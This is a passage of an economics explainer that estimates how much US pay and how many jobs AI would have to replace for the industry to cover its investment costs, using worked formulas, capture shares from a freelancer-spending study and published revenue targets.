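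Different scores often disagree, and some point in opposite directions, so Frank and colleagues tried combining them. A weighted mix of five older sets of scores explained about 30% of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, well above what any single set explained. The mix is therefore a better guide to who may be at risk, but it does not produce a better dollar total, because unemployment risk is different from the share of pay that AI could replace.

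## Turning lost pay into lost jobs

To turn an amount of replaced pay into a number of jobs, divide it by what the affected jobs pay:

jobs lost = pay replaced ÷ average pay of the jobs affected

Suppose AI replaces $1 trillion of compensation, which is about 6% of the US total of $16.5 trillion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put payroll employment at 159.3 million jobs in October. According to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), BLS has since taken 78,000 jobs off its September and October figures, which leaves about 159.2 million in November. For the average job, the sum is:

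$16.5 trillion ÷ 159.2 million jobs ≈ $103,600 per job

$1 trillion ÷ $103,600 ≈ 9.7 million jobs, or 6.1% of the total

The cost per job is a little too high because the compensation total includes soldiers, farm workers and domestic staff, and the payroll count does not. Using $95,500, the average cost of a QCEW job in 2025, would raise the loss to 10.5 million jobs.

Mixing two definitions of pay causes a much bigger error. Dividing $1 trillion of compensation by $69,770, the average wage in BLS's occupational survey, gives 14.3 million jobs. That is nearly 50% more than the correct figure, because the survey leaves out benefits and most bonuses.

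### Whose jobs they are

Few plausible uses of AI would replace a cross-section of all jobs. The table shows how the job count changes if the lost jobs pay more or less than average. The wages are May 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the one for office clerks comes from its *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*. The cost to the employer is $103,600 multiplied by the occupation's wage and divided by $69,770, which assumes that benefits, bonuses and later pay rises add the same percentage to every wage.

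| Lost jobs pay like those of | Survey wage | Cost to employer | Jobs lost per $1 trillion | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $134,940 | $200,000 | 5.0 million | 3.1% |
| Business and financial staff | $95,230 | $141,000 | 7.1 million | 4.4% |
| The average worker | $69,770 | $103,600 | 9.7 million | 6.1% |
| General office clerks | $46,420 | $69,000 | 14.5 million | 9.1% |
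| Fast food and counter workers | $32,150 | $48,000 | 20.9 million | 13.2% |

Employers save the same 6.1% of compensation in every row, but the share of jobs lost varies by a factor of four. The two shares are linked by relative pay:

share of jobs lost = share of pay replaced ÷ (pay in the affected jobs ÷ average pay)

General and operations managers earn 1.93 times the average, so 6.1% of pay is only 3.1% of jobs.

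Each row stands for a level of pay, since no occupation in the table has that many jobs to lose. The country has about 3.5 million general and operations managers, for example. Its 3.9 million fast food and counter workers earn roughly $125 billion in total, so AI would have to eliminate many low-paid occupations to replace $1 trillion. The last row probably also understates the number of jobs, because few of these workers get generous benefits and the survey calculates annual pay for part-time jobs as if they were full-time.

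The choice between the middle rows matters most in practice. In Arnon's data, office support is the group most exposed to AI, and business and financial operations, which includes accountants, is second, with 68.4% of tasks exposed. If employers hand clerical work to AI first, cutting a trillion dollars of pay would eliminate about twice as many jobs as it would if they started with finance and business staff.

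Arnon estimates that 42% of jobs and 40% of labour income are exposed, but these figures don't show that exposed jobs pay less than average, because they measure exposure differently. The 42% counts a whole job if AI could do at least half of its activities, while the 40% counts only the pay for the work that AI could do. In the earlier example of bookkeepers and warehouse workers, half the jobs are exposed by the first rule and 35% of the pay by the second. Applying the second rule to jobs as well gives 32.5%, which is lower than the pay figure because the bookkeepers are both more exposed and better paid.

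### When AI does part of a job

The conversion treats replaced pay as whole jobs, although by Arnon's estimate AI could do everything in only about 1% of them. More often it would take over some of the tasks. If AI does 30% of the work in 100 jobs, the employer can:

- reorganise the work and employ 70 people;
- keep all 100 and cut their week from 40 hours to 28;
- keep all 100 at full hours and produce 43% more, since 100 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.43;
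- keep all 100 and give them other work, such as a backlog that nobody had time for.

If hourly pay stays the same, 30% of the pay stops in the first two cases and none of it stops in the other two. The employer's choice depends heavily on whether customers want the extra output. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

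Take an invented market in which 100 translators each translate 1,000 pages a year and earn $100,000. Customers pay $100 a page, and for simplicity the translators' pay is the only cost. AI then takes over 30% of the work on each page at almost no cost, and competition brings the price down to $70:

pages sold = 100,000 × (100 ÷ 70)^elasticity

translators needed = pages sold × 0.7 ÷ 1,000

| Elasticity | Pages sold | Translators needed |
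|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 119,500 | 84 |
| 1 | 142,900 | 100 |
| 2 | 204,100 | 143 |

If the elasticity is 1, customers keep spending $10 million a year on translation, which still pays for 100 translators. If it is below 1, they spend less and jobs disappear, up to 30 if demand doesn't respond at all. If it is above 1, they spend more and the number of translators rises, even though the technology does 30% of the work.

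The break-even elasticity is 1 only because the AI costs nothing. If an AI company charges $10 a page, the price falls to $80 instead of $70. At an elasticity of 1, customers then buy 125,000 pages, which takes about 88 translators. Keeping all 100 would take an elasticity of about 1.6. So the more AI companies charge per page, the more jobs are lost. Agencies with little competition could also leave the price at $100 and keep the saving. Sales then wouldn't rise, and 30 jobs would be lost whatever the elasticity.

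The elasticity has to describe the whole market. An agency that adopts AI before its rivals may cut its price, win their customers and hire more translators, while the rivals lay people off. Looking only at firms that use AI would then make the effect on jobs seem much better than it is.

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one person to oversee them. Output per worker goes up, but shoppers don't buy more groceries as a result, so three jobs disappear. He also cites the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose pay and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread. That is a weaker example of fixed demand, since people bought far more cloth once it was cheap, but the extra work went to the mills. Growing demand can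 therefore keep up the number of jobs in an industry without helping the people whose skills the machine replaced.

### Four ways to cut the same amount of pay

Employers can reduce pay by laying people off, leaving vacancies unfilled, cutting hours or paying less. BLS's October figures for private employers allow a comparison:

136.0 million jobs × 34.4 hours × $38.00 an hour × 52 weeks ≈ $9.2 trillion

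This leaves out most irregular pay, but it is good enough to show what a 1% cut, about $92 billion a year, would look like in each case.

| Method | Size of a 1% cut | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | 1.36 million jobs | Payroll jobs, layoffs, unemployed people who lost a job |
| Unfilled vacancies | 1.36 million jobs | Payroll jobs and hires, but not layoffs |
| Shorter hours | 21 minutes off the average week | Average hours, people working part-time against their wishes |
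| Lower pay | 38 cents off average hourly pay | Average hourly earnings |

**Unfilled vacancies.** An employer who doesn't replace people when they leave can shrink a department without dismissing anyone. The people who would have been hired lose out. Tawil suggests that if AI makes legal, consulting and financial expertise cheaper, firms in those fields may hire fewer junior staff each year. A graduate who can't find a first job counts as unemployed only while looking for one. In October, 778,000 unemployed people were new entrants to the labour force, compared with 3.2 million who had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

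The unemployment rate can fall even as jobs disappear. In November, payrolls shrank by 6,000, but the rate fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

Job openings are a less direct measure for this method than hires, because an employer can advertise a job for months without filling it. There were 7.7 million openings in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Finance and professional services, two fields highly exposed to AI, led the openings, while hiring and layoff rates held steady, according to Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026). Employers in those fields were evidently still looking for people, but only hiring figures can show whether they hired them.

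**Shorter hours.** BLS counts anyone paid for even one hour of the pay period as having a job, so halving everyone's week would not change the payroll count. It would lower the average workweek, but BLS rounds that figure to a tenth of an hour. Across 136 million private jobs, a tenth of an hour is as much work as about 395,000 jobs, so a change that small can matter more than the headline change in jobs.

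Some people who lose hours are counted among those who work part-time but want full-time work, a group that grew by 339,000 in October to 4.8 million. Most of the increase came from "slack work or business conditions", which could reflect weaker demand, work shifting to software, or something else. Freelancers are harder to track because the payroll count excludes them and the household survey counts them as employed if they did any work in their business that week, even if most of their clients have switched to AI.

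**Lower pay.** Employers can usually lower pay without cutting anyone's salary in dollars, by giving raises smaller than inflation. Hourly pay rose 3% in the year to November, and Rainey puts inflation over roughly the same period at 3.7%. A 0.7% loss of purchasing power across all US wages is worth about $95 billion a year, equal to the pay of 1.1 million average jobs. These figures do not measure how much of the loss, if any, was due to AI.

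Job losses can also raise or lower average hourly pay, even if the remaining workers' pay stays the same. Suppose a company has 50 clerks earning $20 an hour and 50 analysts earning $50, for an average of $35. If AI replaces 10 of the clerks, the average rises to $36.67. If it replaces 10 analysts instead, the average falls to $33.33. To interpret a change in average pay, we therefore also need to know the number of jobs in each occupation.

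### How fast the jobs would go

At today's level of employment, a loss of 1% of US jobs is 1.6 million jobs, 5% is 8.0 million and 10% is 15.9 million. The table spreads each loss evenly over one, five and ten years and doesn't count any new jobs.

| Share of jobs lost | Per month over one year | Per month over five years | Per month over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 133,000 | 27,000 | 13,000 |
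| 5% | 663,000 | 133,000 | 66,000 |
| 10% | 1,327,000 | 265,000 | 133,000 |

Most of these numbers look small next to ordinary turnover. In September 2026, employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people and another 3.4 million quit, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), which summarises BLS data. BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives similar figures for July, with 1.7 million layoffs and 3.1 million quits. If employers cut jobs only by dismissing people, losing 5% of jobs over five years would add about 8% to monthly layoffs, and losing 10% in a single year would add 83%.

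Employers could also avoid layoffs by not replacing people who quit. Even the fastest loss in the table equals 39% of September's quits. But people tend to quit when they can find a better job, so quits would fall just as employers came to depend on them. The people who leave also don't necessarily work in the departments that a company wants to automate.

Comparing job losses from AI with layoffs alone understates their effect, because new hires offset most ordinary layoffs and quits. In September, employers hired 5.4 million people and 5.3 million left or lost their jobs. Payrolls grew by an average of only 48,000 jobs a month in the year before October. An extra loss of 133,000 a month would turn that growth into a decline of 85,000 a month, or about a million jobs a year.

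Slow job losses would be hard to detect. BLS regards a monthly payroll change as statistically significant only if it is about 122,000 or more. Losing 1% of jobs over ten years would mean losing about 159,000 a year, or 13,000 a month. That yearly loss is less than half of the 403,000 jobs that BLS later removed from its estimate of 2025 job growth.

In the recession around the 2008 financial crisis, U.S. employment fell by about 8.7 million jobs, or 6.3%, between January 2008 and February 2010, according to BLS's payroll series. The same percentage of today's jobs would be 10 million, or roughly 400,000 a month for 25 months. Replacing $1 trillion of pay in jobs with average pay would remove nearly as large a share of jobs, 6.1%, if nothing offset the loss.

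Losing 5% of jobs in one year would be much faster than the losses in that recession. Losing 10% over five years would be slower, at 265,000 jobs a month, but would last more than twice as long and end with a bigger loss. Payrolls returned to their earlier peak by 2014, whereas an employer whose software does the work has no reason to rehire when the economy improves.

The pace of job losses in the first year would be a poor guide to their eventual size. Losing 1% of jobs in one year, 5% in five years or 10% in ten years would each mean losing 133,000 jobs a month, so the first twelve months of payroll data would look the same in all three cases.

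## How much pay AI would have to replace to cover its costs

If AI companies needed $1.6 trillion a year and earned all of it by replacing US employees, employers would have to stop paying about $5.3 trillion in compensation, a third of the national total. That assumes AI companies receive 30 cents of every dollar that employers stop paying (a capture share of 0.30). If they receive 3 cents, the amount is $53 trillion, more than three times total US compensation.

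Both results come from the same formula:

pay replaced = revenue needed from replacement ÷ capture share

A company that needs $30 million a year and has a capture share of 0.30 must therefore replace $100 million of pay.

Revenue here means what the final customers pay. When a bank pays Anthropic to use its model Claude, Anthropic spends part of the money renting computers, and the firm that owns the computers spends part of its income on chips. Adding up the sales of Anthropic, the computer owner and the chipmaker would count some of the bank's money three times.

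### Why sellers can't charge the full wage

Suppose an insurer pays a claims processor $100,000 a year, including benefits, and an AI system can do the job. The insurer has to spend $10,000 a year on people who check the system's decisions. It also spends $30,000 once on new software and procedures, which comes to $10,000 a year over three years. It could therefore pay up to $80,000 a year for the AI without losing money. At that price it gains nothing for the trouble and the risk, so it might insist on keeping $30,000 a year. That leaves $50,000 a year for the seller, a capture share of 0.50.

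Competition can push the price much lower. If the system costs $5,000 a year to run, a rival could sell a similar one for $10,000 a year and still make money, and the capture share would be 0.10. The price can fall anywhere between the running cost and the saved wage, depending largely on how many companies sell a good enough system.

*AI's $600B Question*, a June 2024 essay by the Sequoia investor David Cahn, argued that sellers of AI computing have little power over prices. The owner of the only railway between two cities can charge a lot for its use, but many firms can fill a building with GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and rent them out by the hour. When businesses with high fixed costs and a low cost per extra customer compete, as airlines do, they tend to push prices down to that low cost.

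This has not fully happened yet. Lee and Greenbaum (2026) note in *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs, that customers still pay high rents for Nvidia's older chips, possibly because of a temporary shortage of computing.

Cheap models may do more to hold prices down. Baker (2026), in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*, says that most users don't need the best AI and could use Chinese models or the basic ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which cost 50 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If he is right, AI companies can charge high prices only for work that cheap models do badly.

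When prices are low, customers keep most of the benefit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives US consumers $172 billion a year of value beyond what they pay for it. AI companies don't receive that value as revenue, so it doesn't help them cover costs such as data centres.

### What the industry needs to earn

Cahn's estimate is a short multiplication:

revenue needed = Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales × 2 × 2

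The first doubling is needed because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. The second gives the companies between Nvidia and the customer a gross margin of 50%. If a cloud company buys a chip for $50,000, the data centre costs $100,000 per chip, and customers have to pay $200,000.

*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) updated the estimate of the revenue needed to $1.5 trillion in July. That implies $375 billion of Nvidia sales and $750 billion of investment in data centres, which is close to what the largest buyers say they will spend. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up forecasts for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to get $755 billion for 2026, up from $381 billion in 2025. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom.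 If that much is still ordinary spending, the AI part is about $600 billion and the revenue needed is about twice that, $1.2 trillion.

The $1.5 trillion is what customers must pay over the whole life of the equipment bought in one year. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $300 billion a year. Each following year's purchases add another $300 billion a year. If investment stayed at its 2026 level, the industry would need $1.5 trillion a year from customers once it had five years' worth of equipment in use.

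It isn't there yet, because companies invested much less in earlier years. Cahn's four estimates since 2023 can be spread over five years each:

($200 billion + $600 billion + $840 billion + $1,500 billion) ÷ 5 ≈ $630 billion a year

About $630 billion a year would repay what the industry has bought so far, and $1.5 trillion a year would support continued buying at the 2026 rate. Both figures could be too low. Cahn expects his method to increasingly underestimate the amount needed, because memory prices have risen sharply and it leaves out chips from companies other than Nvidia.

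Callum Williams, a writer at *The Economist*, updated Sequoia's $600 billion figure in May 2026 and got $1.6 trillion. *AI要"合理"需年收入1.6万亿美元*, a Chinese site's copy of a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes Williams and calls the figure annual revenue (Marcus 2026). That is right only if the industry keeps investing at the same pace.

Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion is investment from 2026 to 2031, so it isn't directly comparable with these targets. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street forecasts of Nvidia's sales, assume that Nvidia gets 75% of all spending on AI computing, and add the cost of buildings and power. In their forecast, yearly investment grows from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The 2031 figure happens to match Williams's, but it is what companies would spend in a year. Cahn's second doubling would turn it into $3.2 trillion of revenue.

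The total annual cost depends most on how long the chips stay in use. A $50,000 chip costs $10,000 a year if it lasts five years and nearly $16,700 if better chips make it uneconomic after three.

The consulting firm Bain has the highest target. Its *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 and would be $800 billion short even after counting savings from AI. A year later Bain raised the figure to $6 trillion a year by 2031. Quinn (2026), in Bain's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, concludes that AI will have to create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity. According to McGeever (2026), in *You Won’t Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*, Bain expects only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion to come from uses identifiable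 today. The rest would have to come from new products, robots and other autonomous systems. If Cahn's doubling also applied to Bain's figure, companies would be investing $3 trillion a year by 2031, nearly twice as much as Goldman Sachs assumes.

Two commentators give totals between these. Baker thinks AI companies need at least $1 trillion a year to break even, and more likely $1.5 trillion. Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, puts the requirement at $2.5 trillion a year and says AI would have to replace 25 million or 250 million jobs to meet it, depending on how much of AI's value the sellers keep. Those job counts are consistent with a cost of $100,000 a year per job, with sellers keeping all of the value in the first case and 10% in the second.

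The table applies a capture share of 0.30 to each yearly target, as if all the money came from replaced US pay.

| Target | Revenue needed per year | Pay replaced at 0.30 | Share of today's US compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, equipment bought so far | $0.63 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 13% |
| Baker, lower figure | $1.0 trillion | $3.3 trillion | 20% |
| Williams | $1.6 trillion | $5.3 trillion | 32% |
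| Bain in 2025, for 2030 | $2.0 trillion | $6.7 trillion | 40% |
| Ivezic | $2.5 trillion | $8.3 trillion | 51% |
| Bain in 2026, for 2031 | $6.0 trillion | $20 trillion | 121% |

US compensation would be about $20 trillion in 2031 if it grew by 4% a year, so AI would have to replace all of it in the last row's scenario.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expect at least to earn their money back, and calculate how large the AI industry would have to become for that to happen. Their scenarios put it at 8% to 39% of the economy by 2030. Even 8% of today's US output is more than $2.5 trillion. These figures reflect what investors seem to expect, and those expectations may be wrong.

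### What happened when companies stopped hiring freelancers

The capture shares of 0.30 and 0.03 both come from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026). Stevens works at Ramp, which provides payment cards and invoicing software to businesses, so he could see how much thousands of companies paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr and how much they paid OpenAI and Anthropic.

He chose companies that had bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT came out late that year. He sorted them into four groups by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces, and followed them until the third quarter of 2025. ChatGPT became available to all of them at once, but the heaviest users of freelancers had the most to gain from it. If their spending changed more than that of the lightest users, the difference was probably due to AI, since a weak economy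 should have affected both. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Freelance marketplaces' share of total spending fell 15 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed one, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates from these changes that companies in the most exposed group spent about $0.03 more on AI for each $1 less they spent on freelancers. In the next group, the freelance share fell by only 2 points, and the corresponding figure was $0.30.

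The lower ratio may be closer to $0.05, since 0.8 divided by 15 is about 0.05. Stevens also writes of a 20- to 25-fold saving, which corresponds to $0.04 to $0.05. He thinks the true value for freelance work lies between the results for the two groups, which is a wide range. The evidence for the $0.30 end is weaker because the effect in that group was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

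The real capture share could be higher than the study suggests for several reasons. Stevens could not see what companies paid for AI from Google or Microsoft, or for the engineers and computers they needed to use AI in-house. The most exposed companies were also already spending unusually much on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later fall in that spending might have happened without ChatGPT. Some of the work may also have stopped without AI replacing it, as when a start-up gives up on its blog and no longer pays a writer.

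The three-cent figure may also be too high, because it counts everything a company spends on AI, including spending on work that freelancers never did.

Freelancers are also unusually easy to replace. Ramp's *AI's first substitution* notes that companies owe freelancers no severance, can let their contracts run out, and usually give them well-defined tasks that need little knowledge of the company. Replacing an employee costs more in severance, reorganisation and lost know-how. An employer would therefore pay less for AI to replace an employee than to replace a freelancer doing the same work, but replacing the employee may also require a more capable and expensive system. The study can't show which effect is stronger, so neither ratio necessarily holds for the wage bill as a whole.

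Among the companies in Ramp's data, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. AI's share rose more than five times as much as the freelancers' share fell, so most of the money for AI must have come from somewhere else. Companies may have cut other kinds of labour, saved on other software or increased their budgets.

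### Relaxing the assumptions

With the two capture shares, the sums for a $1.6 trillion target are:

$1.6 trillion ÷ 0.30 ≈ $5.3 trillion

$1.6 trillion ÷ 0.03 ≈ $53 trillion

The first amount equals the pay of about 51 million US jobs at the average compensation of $103,600. The second is about 80% of what the world's workers will earn this year, if labour income is about $66 trillion. Replacing every worker on Earth at a capture share of 0.03 would bring in only about $2 trillion a year, so $1.6 trillion can't realistically come from replacing people at the prices that the most exposed companies in Stevens's study paid.

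But AI companies also sell abroad. At a capture share of 0.30, the $5.3 trillion of pay that AI would have to replace is a third of US compensation but only 8% of the world's labour income. Most of the foreign pay worth replacing is in other rich countries, because sellers can earn little by replacing low-paid work.

Many AI sales also replace no workers. *30x in 15 Months* (amkhal, 2026), a commentator's attempt to estimate job losses from AI revenue, assumes that 40% of sales replace labour, based partly on Anthropic's data. In those data, people hand over a whole task in 41% to 49% of conversations in the Claude app, and in about 75% of uses where businesses have connected Claude to their own software. But an employee who hands over a task usually stays on the payroll, so the share of sales that stops someone's pay could be well below 40%.

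The table relaxes the two assumptions in turn. The half of sales from abroad is an invented figure, and the 40% is amkhal's.

| US pay replaced to reach $1.6 trillion | Capture share 0.30 | Capture share 0.10 | Capture share 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales in the US, all replacing workers | $5.3 trillion (32%) | $16 trillion (97%) | $53 trillion (323%) |
| Half of sales abroad | $2.7 trillion (16%) | $8.0 trillion (48%) | $27 trillion (162%) |
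| Half abroad, and 40% of sales replace workers | $1.1 trillion (6%) | $3.2 trillion (19%) | $11 trillion (65%) |

The percentages are shares of US compensation. Even in the most favourable case, AI would have to cut pay by about $1 trillion, the amount in the example that would remove 9.7 million average jobs.

The other 60% of sales, $960 billion a year, would have to come from consumers, from new products, and from tools that help staff without replacing them. Tools for staff could bring in a good part of it. Suppose every one of the 159 million people on US payrolls had an AI assistant that cost the employer $200 a month:

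159.2 million × $2,400 a year ≈ $382 billion

The assistant would add 2.3% to the cost of an average job, so it would pay for itself without any job losses if it made people just over 2.3% more productive.

Raising this revenue from consumers would be harder. *The Economics of AI Scale*, from the investment firm PIMCO, considers a case in which 4.9 billion monthly users bring in $20 a month each, or about $1.2 trillion a year. That would require well over half of the world's 8 billion people, and most current users pay nothing.

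This method doesn't work for new products, because the pay they would replace, if any, is unknown. A drug that AI helped discover might earn billions without taking over anyone's work.

The commentator amkhal also runs the sum in the opposite direction, from sales to jobs. He starts with $69 billion a year for Anthropic and OpenAI in May 2026, and uses a multiplier of 12, meaning that each dollar of AI sales replaces $12 of pay:

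$69 billion × 40% × 12 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 3.3 million jobs

A multiplier of 12 is a capture share of about 0.08. amkhal gets it by lowering Stevens's ratios for two reasons. The first, which belongs in the capture share, is that marketplaces charge fees, so not every dollar spent on them was a freelancer's pay. The second is that some freelancers found other work, but this is an offset and doesn't change how much pay AI replaced. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the displacement happens outside the United States, in places such as Indian and Philippine service centres.

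### What AI companies earn now

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At an annual rate:

($17 billion + $10 billion) × 4 = $108 billion

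$108 billion ÷ $16.5 trillion ≈ 0.65% of US compensation

That is about a fifteenth of $1.6 trillion and a sixth of the $630 billion needed to repay the equipment bought so far. It leaves out Google and every other seller, so the actual gap is somewhat smaller.

The comparison with US pay only shows scale, because both companies sell worldwide. Their revenue figures also aren't directly comparable, because when a cloud company resells an AI model and keeps part of the price, Anthropic records the full amount and OpenAI does not. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue counted these resold models at the full price, while the company's own measure was $50 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The full amount is better for calculating the capture share because it is what customers pay. Raising OpenAI's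 quarterly revenue by 40%, the difference between those two figures, would bring the companies' combined revenue to $124 billion a year, or 0.75% of US compensation.

Neither company covers its costs yet. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Their combined operating costs were therefore about $38 billion, or $154 billion a year. At a capture share of 0.30, covering those costs entirely by replacing pay would require replacing about $510 billion of pay a year, or 3% of US compensation. The $1.6 trillion figure is much higher because it includes equipment that companies have only just bought or are still installing.

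Current sales also allow a rough test of the capture shares. If all $108 billion of sales had replaced pay at a capture share of 0.03, they would have replaced $3.6 trillion of pay, equal to more than a fifth of US compensation. A loss that large would be hard to miss, even spread over the whole world. So either most sales don't replace pay, or sellers capture much more than 3 cents of each dollar of pay they replace. At a capture share of 0.30, the same sales would have replaced at most $360 billion of pay worldwide, which could more easily go unnoticed.

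### How many workers' worth of AI the chips can run

Replacing pay on this scale also takes enough computing to do the work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its hardware in 2025, when its main model was GPT-5:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens that match one person's working day

Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways. One divided OpenAI's computing capacity, about 10 trillion trillion calculations a day, by the roughly 100 billion to 600 billion calculations GPT-5 needed per token, which gives between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The other multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

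The second number is harder, and the two methods for it give very different answers. One method assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million digital workers

The other method uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task takes a person and whether AI can do it. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day:

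19 trillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 2.4 million

19 trillion ÷ 800,000 ≈ 24 million

The methods give different estimates because a token of AI output and a token of human thought don't do the same amount of work. A person's thinking amounts to about 30,000 tokens an hour, and GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many for an hour-long software task. For translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person does. An estimate for the whole economy therefore depends on the mix of work, and software tasks may not be representative. Epoch AI combined the methods into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

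The estimate applies only to tasks that the AI can already do, so it does not show that OpenAI could have taken over 7 million jobs.

Epoch AI's figures also provide a separate check on the capture share. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 for a task that takes a software engineer an hour, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. The seller would receive 1% to 20% of the replaced pay, close to the range in Stevens's study. For an average US job, which costs about $50 an hour assuming full-time hours, the share would be 2% to 20%. At those prices, AI that did the work of 51 million people would bring in about $107 billion to $1.1 trillion a year. The industry would therefore miss the $1.6 trillion target even after replacing a third of US compensation.

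Newer models change every input to these estimates. More chips can produce more tokens. Larger models need more calculations per token, so the same chips produce fewer tokens, and long tasks can leave chips idle while they wait for data from memory. A model that finishes a task in fewer tokens raises the estimate based on METR's tasks but not the one based on thinking speed.

Suppose OpenAI had four times as many chips, each token took twice as many calculations, and the model needed half as many tokens per task. The number of tokens would double, so the thinking-speed method would give 160 million digital workers instead of 80 million. The METR method would give 10 million to 96 million, four times as many as before, because it also accounts for the tokens needed per task. These changes are hypothetical, but real ones could easily be as large, so the estimate for GPT-5 is a poor guide to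 how many digital workers today's hardware could run.

Doing $5.3 trillion worth of work at GPT-5's rates would take between 41 trillion and 412 trillion tokens a day, or 2 to 22 times what OpenAI produced in 2025. That seems within reach of an industry investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Earning $1 trillion by selling tokens at Baker's price of 50 cents per million would be much harder, because AI companies would have to sell 2 million trillion tokens a year, almost 300 times OpenAI's output in 2025.

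### Work that needs robots

Chips alone can't replace the pay of people who lay bricks or bathe patients. In the McKinsey study by Yee and colleagues, software could do 44% of US work hours and robots another 13%. The remaining 43% mixes physical jobs that robots can't yet do with work that depends on dealing with people, so physical work as a whole must make up between 13% and 56% of hours.

At average pay, the 13% of hours would be worth about $2.1 trillion a year in compensation, and the 44% about $7.3 trillion. The first figure is probably too high, because many physical jobs, such as cleaning, pay less than average. Replacing $5.3 trillion of compensation with software alone would mean automating nearly three-quarters of the work that software could do even under laboratory conditions.

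Bain's target depends on robots and new products much more than the other targets do. If AI companies replaced every hour on McKinsey's list and kept 30 cents of each dollar of pay, they would earn about $2.2 trillion a year in the United States from software and about $640 billion from robots. The total is less than half of Bain's $6 trillion target.

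## How many new jobs, or what pay rises, would offset the loss

When people say that new work will make up for what AI replaces, they may mean that it will restore the number of jobs, workers' total pay, or the pay of the people who lost their jobs. In CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an investment newsletter's fictional account of an AI slump, a product manager loses a $180,000 job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. The number of jobs hasn't changed, but total pay has fallen by $135,000. If her old employer shared that sum among her former colleagues, total pay would recover, but she would still earn $45,000.

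Most forecasts count jobs. They say little about the wage bill unless they also say what the new jobs pay.

### The sums for new jobs and for pay rises

Total pay recovers when the new jobs pay as much altogether as the lost ones did:

new jobs needed = jobs lost × old pay ÷ new pay

If AI replaces 10 million jobs that cost employers $100,000 each, and new jobs cost $60,000:

10 million × $100,000 ÷ $60,000 ≈ 16.7 million

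That is 6.7 million more jobs than there are displaced workers. People who were already unemployed, people outside the labour force, or workers taking a second job would have to fill the extra jobs. If only the 10 million displaced workers fill the new jobs, one each, they would recover 60% of the lost pay.

The pay lost and the pay in new jobs have to be measured the same way. A job with a $60,000 salary costs an employer about $72,600 once benefits and social insurance add 21%, and 13.8 million new jobs at that cost would offset the loss.

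At the recent pace of 48,000 extra jobs a month, adding 16.7 million jobs would take 29 years. Employers could probably add jobs faster, because the recent pace partly reflects a shortage of new workers. Barr (2026), a Federal Reserve governor, said in February that both job creation and labour force growth had been near zero over the previous year. Millions of displaced workers would give employers more people to hire, though perhaps at lower pay.

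If no new jobs appear, the remaining workers' pay has to rise. Call the share of pay lost *d*. The remaining workers then earn 1 − *d* of the old total, and their pay has to grow by:

1 ÷ (1 − *d*) − 1 = *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

The table also spreads each rise over ten years.

| Share of pay lost | Pay rise needed | Per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
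| 25% | 33.3% | 2.9% |
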